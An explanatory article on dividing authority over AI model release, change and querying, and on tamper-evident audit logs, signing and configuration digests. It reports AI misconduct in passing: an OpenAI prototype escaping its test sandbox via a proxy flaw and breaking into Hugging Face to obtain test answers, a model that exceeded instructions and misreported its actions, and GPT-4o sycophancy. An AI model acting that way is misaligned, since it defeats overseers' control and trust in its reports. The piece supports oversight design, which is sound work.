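# Separating authority over generative AI models and keeping tamper-evident records of their outputs

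## The three permissions over a model and the purpose of an audit log

A generative AI model is a program that produces text, images, code or other content in response to a request. An organisation that builds or runs one must decide who may put it into use, who may alter it afterwards and who may send it requests. One safeguard for such decisions is separation of duties, a rule much older than AI that no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive action. It is usually paired with an audit log, an ordered record of actions and decisions that others can examine later. A log is tamper-evident if an examiner can detect that someone has altered or deleted part of it.

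Accountants divided authority and kept tamper-evident records before there were computers. One clerk ordered the goods, another paid for them, and both wrote in ink so that changes would show. Computer security researchers turned these practices into formal rules in the 1970s and 1980s, and those rules are the starting point for controlling AI models today.

### Release, change and query

A language model consists mainly of its weights, often billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns input into output. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model outside the developer's control. Most users never handle the weights directly and instead send messages to a serving stack, the software and machines that load the weights, assemble the input, run the model and return the result. The stack usually adds a system prompt,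 a standing set of instructions that the operator places before each user's message. It may also fetch documents for the model to draw on (retrieval), filter inputs and outputs, and apply decoding settings, which control how long and varied the answers are.

Release is permission for a stated group, inside or outside the developer, to use a particular model version. It risks giving people access to a capability or a flaw that nobody has assessed. If the developer publishes the weights, the decision is also permanent, because the developer cannot recall copies the way it can switch off a hosted service.

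The change permission covers any edit that can alter a deployed model's outputs, including edits to the weights, system prompt, retrieval sources, filters or serving code. The danger is that the deployed model may no longer be the one that testers examined. A new line in the system prompt can affect every answer without changing the weights, so an inspector who checks only the weights will miss it.

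A query is a request from a person or program that produces an output. Even a properly released and unaltered model can help a stranger write malware or disclose a customer's file to the wrong employee. Queries far outnumber releases and changes. No committee can consider each one, so software has to apply the rules.

Permissions to query, change and release a model should be granted separately because different people need them. A call-centre worker who queries a model all day doesn't need to edit its prompt, and the engineer who edits the prompt doesn't need to decide whether next year's model is released to the public. The permissions also interact. Someone who can change the serving code can remove the check on who may query the model, so granting change permission too widely undermines a strict rule on queries.

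Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) describe a hypothetical case in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. A bank trains a supplier's model further on customer-service transcripts and its own mortgage policies, after a risk committee approves the model and the data. Engineers write prompt templates, connect the product catalogue and switch the assistant on for some customers. Months later, a customer follows the assistant's guidance, and the bank's underwriters find that the recommended mortgage does not suit the customer's income. Reviewers now need to know which version was answering at the time, which prompt and settings it used, who had approved that deployment, and whether anyone had since applied an emergency fix. In many current deployments, according to Ojewale and colleagues, that information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files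 and email threads.

### Identity, privilege and proof

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that person or program may perform a given action. For example, a security key shows that a request comes from Ana, and a permission list then lets her query the model but not edit its prompt.

Least privilege means giving users and programs only the access they need for their jobs. For example, a program that counts queries for billing can read the counts but not the weights.

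A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data in a way that makes it infeasible to find a different input with the same value. If an operator records the hash of a system prompt and somebody later deletes a comma from the prompt, its new hash will not match the recorded one.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given piece of data and anyone with the matching public key can check. When Ben, who reviews prompt edits, approves a new prompt by signing its hash, an auditor can later confirm that his key was used to sign exactly that text. The signature doesn't prove that Ben himself used the key. Attribution, which means linking a recorded action to the person or component that performed it, therefore depends as much on how well Ben guards the key as on the mathematics.

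### From two keys to an append-only log

The idea of splitting a permission entered the computing literature largely through Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Its eight design principles include least privilege and separation of privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder credit Roger Needham with recognising that the second is relevant to computers. It holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because the owner can give the keys to different people, programs or organisations, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command.

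Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that a permission list protects a file only if control over the list is restricted too. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could get at a file, they wrote, one must check whether O'Hara has access, can change who has access, can change who may make that change, and so on. Anyone auditing control over a model has to check the same series of permissions.

Saltzer and Schroeder expected much less from records. Analysts of physical security had suggested that a reliable record of a break-in could replace more elaborate prevention. For example, a thief can easily break into a flimsy file cabinet with an unbreakable padlock, but the next person to use the cabinet will see the damage. Saltzer and Schroeder replied that computer break-ins usually leave no physical damage, and that a clever attacker can undo any record the system made of the intrusion. Their objection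 still applies to any log that an attacker can alter.

Twelve years later, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney gave the log and the split permission equal importance. They observed that military security was mostly about stopping people from reading secrets, while businesses worried more about fraud and error, and so about who could alter the books and by what procedure. In their standard example, an employee who can place an order, record the delivery and authorize the payment can pay an invented supplier for goods that never arrive. If different employees take those steps, they have to conspire to commit the fraud.

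The model has five certification rules (C1 to C5), which people must check by inspection, and four enforcement rules (E1 to E4), which the computer applies. Clark and Wilson wrote them for accounts and inventories, but they also closely fit a deployed system prompt. The six most directly relevant to divided authority and logging are below.

| Rule | Requirement | Applied to a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
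| E1 | Only certified procedures may alter protected data, and each only the data specified for it | The deployment program alone can write the live prompt; nobody edits the file by hand |
| E2 | The system holds a list of which user may run which procedure on which data, and refuses everything else | Ana may submit edits to the mortgage assistant's prompt and to no other |
| C3 | A certifier confirms that the list respects separation of duties | Nobody on the list can both submit and approve the same edit |
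| E3 | The system authenticates each user who tries to run a procedure | Ana logs in with her own security key, never a shared one |
| C4 | Every procedure writes to an append-only log whatever a reader needs to reconstruct the operation | The program records the old text, the new text, the time, the submitter and the approver |
| E4 | Only the certifier of a procedure may change the lists attached to it, and the certifier may not run it | The officer who decides who is on the list cannot deploy a prompt |

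The remaining rules concern the validity of the data. C1 requires people to certify the procedures that check the data, and C2 requires them to certify the procedures that transform it. Under C5, any procedure that accepts untrusted input must convert that input safely or reject it.

E4 answers the O'Hara problem by ending the escalation of permissions at a person who gains nothing directly from escalating them. C4 depends heavily on E1. If certified procedures are the only route to the data and each of them writes to the log, the log is complete, meaning it contains every event it should. One engineer with direct write access to the prompt file is enough to break this completeness.

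Clark and Wilson treated the log as another item of protected data, which the certified procedures could add to but not remove from. This protects the log against ordinary users but does little against whoever administers the underlying machine, a threat that the cryptographic methods address.

That October, a workshop met in Waltham, Massachusetts, in response to the paper. The workshop's sponsors included the security groups of two professional societies and the National Bureau of Standards, the US agency that became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

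### Why each half needs the other

Suppose Ana proposes an edit to the mortgage assistant's prompt, Ben approves it, and the bank keeps no log. The two-person check works at the time of the edit, but when a customer complains months later, the bank has only the current prompt, which other people have since edited several times. Ana and Ben may remember the edit differently, and neither can prove their version. Ben also has less reason to read the next edit carefully, because nobody will be able to establish what he approved.

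Now suppose the bank keeps a detailed log, but one administrator, Carl, both deploys prompts and runs the storage that holds the log. Carl can loosen the prompt for an afternoon, restore it, and delete the log entries for both changes. He could also keep the entries and replace his name with Ana's. Either way, the log still looks orderly, and an auditor who trusts it will clear Carl or blame Ana.

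Hash chains and Merkle trees link records so that editing any one of them changes a value computed from all of them. If Carl holds the only copy of that value, he can recompute it after an edit and nobody will notice, so somebody else has to keep a copy. The cryptography therefore also depends on separation of duties, here between the operator of the log and the people who check it.

The log in turn helps deter collusion, where separation is weakest. Two people who agree to cheat can defeat any two-person rule, but if neither can alter the log, they leave a lasting record with both their names on it, which makes a conspiracy riskier to join.

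### The modern controls

The present-day counterparts of these rules are in NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Control AC-5 (separation of duties) requires an organisation to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to define access authorizations that support the separation. NIST leaves the choice of duties mostly to the organisation, but its commentary gives the example that staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. That rules out Carl's job as the bank has defined it. NIST also acknowledges a limit, describing the control as reducing the risk of abuse "without collusion".

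Control AU-9 requires an organisation to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorized access, modification and deletion, and to alert named staff when it detects any of these. The basic control does not by itself restrict an administrator with legitimate control of the log storage, because that person is authorized. NIST addresses this gap with optional enhancements. One allows only a subset of privileged users to manage logging, because privileged users who are being audited may interfere with the audit or alter its records. Others call for storing audit records on a physically separate system, using signed hashes, and requiring two people's approval before anyone moves or deletes the records. NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

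NIST groups its controls into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a searchable copy of the catalogue, lists AC-5 (separation of duties) in the moderate and high baselines only, and AU-9 (protection of audit information) in all three. An organisation that rates its system as low-impact must therefore protect its log but need not separate duties, which on the argument above gives it only half of the safeguard.

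The catalogue predates the spread of generative models, and as of October 2026 NIST was still adapting its controls to components such as model weights and configuration settings. The project is called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (an executive order has told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for AI). A draft outline from NIST (2026), on predictive rather than generative AI, extends least privilege to "users, services, models, and pipelines", so it treats a model as something that holds permissions as well as something people need permission to use. The outline's provisional list of controls to adapt includes neither AC-5 nor AU-9. NIST describes the list as incomplete and assumes that organisations already apply the moderate baseline, which contains both. Organisations must still work out for themselves which duties around a model need separating.

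### Tamper-evident logs and accountable people

A tamper-proof log is one that nobody could alter. Write-once discs, another of the AU-9 enhancements, come close for data already on the disc, but a person can still destroy the disc or falsify a record before it is written to it. With a tamper-evident log, Carl may still succeed in changing the record. The design ensures only that an examiner who holds the right reference value can detect the change, and someone has to carry out that check. Writers do not always distinguish the two ideas. Ojewale and colleagues, for instance, list "immutability" as a property of a good audit trail and then accept either tamper-evident or read-only entries as meeting it.

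Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which model version, configuration and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. Accountability also requires identifiable people, a body that can question them (an internal review, a regulator or a court) and the possibility of consequences. A bank could trace a bad answer to the exact prompt and settings but still not know who gave the approval, because nine engineers share the account it came from. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal, the entity to which a system grants permissions, as "the unit of accountability", and had a separate term for a principal that several individuals use.

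For this reason, Ojewale and colleagues want approvals, waivers and the reasons behind them recorded in the same log as the technical events. In their mortgage case, the reviewers could then see who on the risk committee had approved the model and its training data. They could also see whether anyone had ever approved letting the assistant recommend a particular mortgage and, if so, whom to call in.

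## Authorizing a release

If a committee approves a model only by name, such as "the new mortgage model", the training team can later copy a slightly retrained version to the servers without breaking any rule that a computer could check. A controlled release therefore starts from an exact set of files and ends with a serving system that loads only those files.

### From candidate to running model

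Elena leads the team that trains the bank's mortgage model, and she wants call-centre staff to start using a new version. A program computes the hash of every file the version needs: the weights and the smaller files that control how software loads them. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and the hash of the manifest identifies the whole version. If the team trains the model for another hour, or compresses the weights to fit cheaper hardware, the manifest's hash changes and the result is a new candidate for release.

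Testers then attach their evidence. Each evaluation report has to give the manifest hash of the version tested, along with the prompt, filters and settings, because a model may behave well with its filters on and badly without them. This evidence can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled a planned release after tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then misreport what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Kapoor's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Release After Safety Concerns* (2026) identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra.

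If the evidence is good enough, named approvers sign a short statement containing the manifest hash, the hashes of the evaluation reports, the group that may use the model and an expiry date. Elena proposed the release, so she cannot approve it. The approval covers only the files and group in the statement, so Ben's signature on a release to 300 call-centre staff does not permit anyone to offer the model to the bank's customers.

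Before loading the weights, the serving stack recomputes the hashes, verifies that enough different people on the approver list have signed, and checks the expiry date and the group. If any check fails, it logs the attempt and refuses to load the model, because the signatures alone can't prevent a release.

The check does not cover edits to the serving code or the prompt, which need separate approvals. Customers outside the bank also cannot see that the check ran, and proving to an outsider which weights are running requires additional mechanisms.

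### Model signing

Software publishers have signed their programs for decades, and the same technique works on weights. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of its OpenSSF Model Signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes the files in a model's folder, builds the manifest, signs it and saves the signature in a small separate file distributed with the model. Anyone who receives the model can use the tool to recompute the hashes, and it reports an error if a file has changed or is missing.

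The awkward part of any signing scheme is looking after the secret key, which an approver may lose or leave on a stolen laptop. Sigstore, a free signing service that works with the OpenSSF tool, avoids long-lived keys:

1. Ben logs in with his ordinary work account, and his computer generates a new pair of keys.
2. Sigstore checks the login and issues a certificate that ties the public key to Ben's email address for about ten minutes.
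3. Ben's computer signs the manifest and throws the secret key away.
4. Sigstore enters the signature in a public append-only log, so that a verifier can later confirm that it dates from those ten minutes.

However, anyone who takes over Ben's work account can sign as Ben. A public log also reveals that the bank has signed something. An organisation with an unannounced model may prefer to run its own copy of the service or to use ordinary keys, which the OpenSSF tool also accepts.

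A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or account signed these exact files, but it does not show that anybody tested the model or that the training data were clean. If an attacker slips poisoned data into the training set and Elena's team signs the resulting model, it will still pass verification. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends applying two existing standards for secure software development to AI models, so that each deployed model has a "chain of custody" leading back to the company that developed it. This chain identifies where a model came from but does not establish that the model is safe.

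The meaning of a signature depends on the statement being signed. The serving system must not accept "I built these files" in place of "I approve these files for call-centre use". Signatures also remain mathematically valid after testers discover a flaw, so an attacker could bring back a flawed old version with its original approvals unless the system also checks for expired and withdrawn versions.

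### Multi-party authorization

Anthropic's 2023 post also argued for "two-party control" over all the systems that companies use to develop, train, host and deploy the most capable models. In the design it described, nobody has persistent access to critical production systems. An engineer who needs access asks a coworker for it, gives a business reason and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic called this multi-party authorization and noted that major technology companies already used it to defend against insiders and advanced attackers. Anthropic was still putting the design in place, so the post is evidence of what one developer thought necessary in 2023 but not of any developer's current practice.

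Under Anthropic's rule, a coworker approves a period of access, and during that time the engineer can do things the coworker never had in mind. A release signature covers only one set of files. But release signatures would be weak without such a rule, because an engineer with permanent control of the serving machines could switch off the signature check and load any weights.

Requiring a second approver can reduce the risk of an unauthorized release. Suppose the bank has five approvers, and an attacker has an independent 2% chance of compromising each of them in a given year, whether by bribery or by stealing a password. If any one approver can release a model, the attacker fails only when all five hold out, which has a probability of 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. The attacker therefore has a 9.6% chance of success, and appointing more people who can each act alone increases that chance.

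If a release needs any two of the five, an attacker who compromises exactly one also fails. The probability of compromising exactly one is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 9.2%. Subtracting this leaves a risk of 0.38%, which is 25 times lower.

Real approvers are rarely independent. The bank may manage all five approvers' laptops through one system, whose administrator can install software on all of them. All five may report to the same executive, whose bonus depends on the launch. The last column of the table adds a 1% chance that some such event compromises all five approvers at once.

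| Approvals needed | Risk if approvers are independent | Risk with a 1% shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Two of five | 0.38% | 1.4% |
| Three of five | 0.008% | 1.0% |

A third signature cuts the risk about fiftyfold if the approvers are independent, but only from 1.4% to 1.0% with the shared failure, because extra signatures don't help against an event that compromises every approver. The bank would do better to keep two signatures and choose approvers who have different managers and separately managed laptops.

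Deadlines weaken the two-person rule even if the attacker never reaches a second person. When the launch is tomorrow, a busy colleague may sign whatever the first approver has signed. If that happens half the time, the risk rises from 0.38% to about 5%, more than half the risk with a single approver. All these inputs are illustrative, and an organisation would struggle to estimate its own.

### Who signs off

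At the leading developers, one or two executives have tended to make the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended what safeguards a model needed, and the chief executive or a designee then made the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the process, and the board could reverse the decision. The advisory group and the committee still had a role in July 2026, when OpenAI (2026) promised to take the lessons of a security incident to them.

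Under Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether to deploy a model. If they decided to deploy it, they first had to share that decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors.

In this calculation, OpenAI's arrangement counts as needing one approver, with a board that could step in afterwards, and Anthropic's as needing two. Anthropic's two approvers worked for the same company and faced the same launch dates, so the benefit of the second was probably smaller than calculated, because the figures assume independent approvers.

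### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Two companies reviewing a model together should be more independent of each other than two colleagues. Microsoft and OpenAI created such a body, the joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft (2023) dates the board's processes to 2021 in an account of its policies for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its deployment in a product. Their teams documented for the board how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft listed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, among the models that had gone through this process.

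However, some users in India encountered an unfamiliar Microsoft chatbot months before that. Fortune (2023) found a post on Microsoft's support forum, dated 23 November 2022, in which a user said a chatbot named Sydney had called them "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic. Microsoft said at the time that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

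In a June 2024 New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, said Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval first. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed this. Shaw said the India tests had used no OpenAI model, and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 product in early 2023.

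In April 2026 a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz supported Kokotajlo on the main points. It drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). The New Yorker reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, then a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it. Madhyamam also reports that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having advised against the test.

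Madhyamam reports that Microsoft later reversed Shaw's denial about the model and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The confirmation does not cover the missing clearance, for which the evidence is still Kokotajlo's second-hand account and the New Yorker's reporting.

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, produced sworn testimony about safety reviews but little about India. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked an expert witness about complaints over Microsoft's testing of a version of GPT-4, according to a Business Insider report reposted by SarkariForms, but his question is not evidence that the complaints were true.

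In more direct testimony about a separate episode, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered no, according to Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...*.

Molo's expert, the law professor David Schizer, was asked to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, according to the Piedmont Exedra. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and his answer relied on Molo's version of the facts. The principle is still sound for any approval rule, because one harmless outcome does not show that the next unreviewed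 model will be harmless.

OpenAI called Jeremy Kolter, a board member and AI safety researcher, who testified that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. He joined the board in August 2024, well after these events. On 18 May 2026 the judge dismissed Musk's claims because Musk had filed them too late, so the verdict does not establish whether anyone bypassed a review.

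If the New Yorker's account is right, the Deployment Safety Board had formal authority, but Microsoft could give users the model without its approval. A signature check on Bing's servers would have meant that Microsoft had to bypass the board deliberately, not just by omission. It might not have stopped the test, since Microsoft ran those servers and could have removed the check. To bind a company that owns the machines, someone else must hold part of the control. For example, the partners could encrypt the weights and split the decryption key between them, so that neither could load the model alone. This would protect only the encrypted copy, because whoever runs the machine may be able to copy the weights once they are decrypted.

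### Internal use

A developer's staff use a model before anyone else does, so a rule that applies only at public launch doesn't cover their early use. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' refusals and left its usual safeguards off to see the most they could do. One of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release publicly.

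The test machines could fetch software packages only through an internal proxy. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that proxy and used it to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it.

The researchers testing this prototype had permission to use a particular version of the model, and that permission was a release. A review that began only when someone proposed a public launch would never have examined the prototype. A signed approval for the release would name the team, set an end date, and list which safeguards were off and what the test machines could reach over the network.

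Internal approvals have to come in stages, because nobody can evaluate a model without first running it. The earliest approval rests on almost no evidence, so it should cover only a few people on an isolated network. Later approvals can extend to other researchers, then to all staff, and eventually to customers.

Signatures alone would probably not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI regarded the test environment as highly isolated, and approvers who relied on that description would have had little reason to refuse. But they might have asked who had tested the isolation, and the approvers' names would have been attached to the answer.

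Encrypting a withdrawn model's files makes the withdrawal harder to reverse. Removing researchers from an access list only stops people who go through the list. Encryption also keeps the files unreadable to someone who later copies them straight from storage. But a single engineer who holds the decryption key could undo the withdrawal, so decryption should require two people as well.

### Urgent fixes

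Extra approvals take time, and some faults need fixing quickly. After the July incident, OpenAI tightened its controls on infrastructure configuration "at the cost of research velocity". Anthropic conceded in 2023 that security can interfere with productivity, though it argued that good design limits the effect. Neither company gave a figure for the delay.

Requiring more approvals also makes it harder for the bank to authorize an urgent release. If the model starts disclosing customers' files at three in the morning, and each of the five approvers has an even chance of answering the phone, at least one will answer 97% of the time, at least two 81%, and at least three 50%. A three-signature rule would therefore block an urgent release on half of such nights, while adding little protection against a shared failure.

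Much of this difficulty disappears if the bank requires two people to grant permission but only one to withdraw it. The engineer on call can then switch off the faulty version, or go back to an earlier one whose approvals are still valid, without a new signature. If someone abused that power, the mortgage assistant would go down, which would be a nuisance. But where people's safety depends on a model staying available, switching it off is itself a sensitive action. In its commentary on dual authorization, its name for a two-person rule, NIST tells organisations to consider the rule's risks when public safety needs an immediate response.

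The harder case is a flaw in every approved version, which only new weights will fix. The bank could let one approver release the repaired version alone, with an automatic alert to the other four. The serving system would stop running that version after 24 hours unless a second approver had signed. Until then the bank is back to the one-person rule, so an attacker who controls one approver will be tempted to declare an emergency. The alert therefore has to use a channel that the approver cannot switch off. Someone also has to count how often approvers use the exception, because if they use it every week, the bank no longer has a two-person rule.

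## Authorizing changes to a deployed model

Staff keep adjusting the bank's mortgage assistant after it is deployed. Ana rewrites the prompt when interest rates change, another team adds new leaflets to the documents the assistant can look up, and an engineer loosens a filter that blocks too many harmless answers. None of these edits changes the weights, so the signed release stays valid even though the assistant's answers change.

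### What can change behind one name

| Part | An edit that changes the answers |
|---|---|
| Weights | More training on call transcripts makes the assistant too agreeable |
| Adapter (a small set of extra weights that tunes the model for one task) | Someone loads the car-loan adapter instead of the mortgage one |
| System prompt | Ana deletes a warning |
| Retrieval index | An old leaflet returns, and the assistant quotes last year's rate |
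| Filters | A looser threshold lets through a customer's account number |
| Decoding settings | A shorter limit cuts off the risk notice at the end |
| Serving code | A bug drops the system prompt from long conversations |

Nothing forces anyone to change a model's version name when one of these parts changes. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to it over the next year, all under the same name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new training.

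One set of weights can also behave in two ways. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison noted in *14 posts tagged “grok”* that a setting sent with the request determines whether xAI's Grok 4 Fast reasons at length before answering or answers directly, using the same weights in both cases.

### The configuration digest

A configuration digest is one hash that identifies the exact weights, prompt, settings and code serving a model at a given moment. A program computes it much as it computes the hash of a release manifest, from a list of the parts' names and hashes in a fixed order:

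D = H(weights: h₁, adapter: h₂, prompt: h₃, index: h₄, filters: h₅, settings: h₆, code: h₇)

Here H is the hash function, h₁ to h₇ are the hashes of the parts, and D is the digest. The names keep the list unambiguous when a part, such as the adapter, is absent.

Suppose Ana deletes one line from the prompt, "Do not recommend a particular mortgage." The values below are invented and shortened.

| Part | Hash before | Hash after |
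|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e… | 7c1e… |
| Adapter | 05ab… | 05ab… |
| **System prompt** | **e94f…** | **2b60…** |
| Retrieval index | d370… | d370… |
| Filters | 418c… | 418c… |
| Decoding settings | aa09… | aa09… |
| Serving code | 63f2… | 63f2… |
| **Configuration digest** | **91d3…** | **c8f7…** |

The new digest shows that something changed, the list shows that it was the prompt, and comparing the two prompt files shows which line is missing.

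Approvers can't tell from the digest how much a change matters, because correcting a typo changes it as thoroughly as replacing the model. If a retrieval index took in new documents every hour, the digest would also change every hour, and approvers would soon stop reading what they signed. The bank could freeze the index once a day and approve each day's copy. It could instead approve the program that adds documents and let the digest cover that program, but then a wrong leaflet could reach customers without anyone approving it.

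The digest also does not cover anything a model looks up on the open internet. In July 2025 xAI found that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The answer came from new material on the web, so a digest of Grok's own parts could have stayed the same. xAI then added a line to the prompt about not trusting outside sources on Grok's identity, and that edit would have changed the digest.

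### A controlled change

A careful route for Ana's next prompt edit has six steps:

1. Ana writes the edit in a repository, a store that keeps every earlier version of a file, and gives her reason. A program computes the digest of the whole configuration with her edit in it.
2. Ben compares the old and new text and signs the new digest. The system would refuse Ana's signature on her own edit.
3. Automated tests put a fixed set of questions to that exact configuration, including some that earlier versions got wrong.
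4. A deployment program checks Ben's signature and the test results, then copies the files to the servers. It runs under its own identity, which cannot edit the repository. Ana can edit the repository but cannot write to the servers.
5. The servers send 1% of conversations to the new configuration, then 10%, then all of them.
6. If complaints or errors rise, the program restores the previous configuration.

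Ben signs the digest rather than just the prompt because edits can interact. Suppose the filter team loosens a filter while he is reading. Each edit may be harmless alone, but nobody has tested them together. The digest then no longer matches Ben's signature, so the deployment program stops until the tests have run again and he has signed the new combination. With many teams, this creates a queue because every completed change invalidates the approvals still waiting.

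The division in step 4 limits what an attacker can do with one stolen account. With Ana's account, the attacker can propose a malicious prompt but can't deploy it. The servers should also check the signature themselves, so that someone who takes over the deployment program can't add their own prompt. Any edit to the deployment program or the list of approvers has to go through the same six steps.

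A first day at 1% of traffic with no serious errors is only weak evidence that the new prompt is safe. If the assistant has 20,000 conversations a day and the prompt causes a serious error in one of every 2,000, a day at 1% covers 200 conversations. The chance that at least one of them contains the error is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰, or 9.5%. A day at 10% raises the chance to 63%, and a day at full traffic would produce about ten errors. The early stages mainly limit how many customers a bad edit reaches.

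Rollback should restore the whole earlier configuration. If an engineer restores only the old prompt, it may run with a newer filter that nobody has tested it with. Rollback also doesn't help a customer who has already acted on a wrong answer.

### Emergency access

The controlled route can take hours, and it can fail. If the deployment program crashes while the assistant is quoting wrong rates, the engineer on call needs another way to correct it. Emergency access is a temporary permission to change the live system without prior approval. It carries more risk than switching the assistant off, because it can show customers new text that nobody has reviewed.

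The controlled route produces the ordinary records, so an edit that bypasses it leaves none. The emergency tool has to keep its own record of who opened the tool, when and why, with the digest before and after the edit. It should write the first entry before granting access and send that entry to storage the engineer can't alter. The permission should expire automatically, perhaps after an hour.

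Someone other than the engineer reviews the edit within a day or so and either sends it through the normal steps or removes it. Besides improving security, the review keeps a needed fix from being lost, because the next ordinary deployment will overwrite a fix that exists only on the servers and bring the fault back.

A separate monitoring program can compare the running system's digest every minute with the approved digests and those from open emergency sessions. If the digest matches none of them, somebody has changed the system without approval or an open emergency session.

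### The prompt edits at xAI

Grok also answers users' posts as a bot on the social network X. In February 2025 it briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee for an unapproved edit to the prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). In a since-deleted post that Willison quotes, Babuschkin wrote that the employee had thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. A rule requiring a second person to approve changes would have caught the edit regardless of the employee's intent.

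At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited Grok's prompt again, and the bot began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes xAI's statement that the edit dictated a specific response on a political topic and violated company policy. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok also later cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, which xAI attributed to the same unauthorized change.

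The edit had bypassed xAI's review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and let the public comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from changing prompts without review, and a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed. But heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that xAI did not explain how one person could have such broad access to the prompt, or why nobody noticed at first. Those details matter because staff who can write directly to the live prompt can skip any review.

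Publishing the prompts did not help much when Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself MechaHitler on July 8. Willison at first suspected a line in the published prompt that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI attributed the failure to other code, outside the language model. Its engineers experimented with Grok's instructions and blamed three different lines, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". These lines were not in the prompts that xAI had published, so anyone who had read every published change would have suspected the wrong text, as Willison did.

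The software developer Ian Bicking doubted that a prompt alone could explain the behaviour, because a small prompt edit does not make other companies' models behave that way. If Bicking is right, xAI's weights also had a weakness that better control over prompts would not have fixed.

xAI did publish two more prompt fixes in mid-July, including the one about Grok's surname. Willison noted that the company was updating the repository by hand and urged it to make each deployment update the files automatically. xAI describes the repository as covering its chat assistant and the bot on X. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found further prompts, for personas that included a therapist and a conspiracy theorist, exposed on Grok's own website. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, an entry in a directory of open-source projects, still listed the repository a year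 after xAI created it. The files have therefore stayed public, but that doesn't establish that xAI has kept them up to date or that they match what Grok runs.

### The update that OpenAI approved and withdrew

In April 2025, an OpenAI update that had gone through review made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main training signal that prevented sycophancy.

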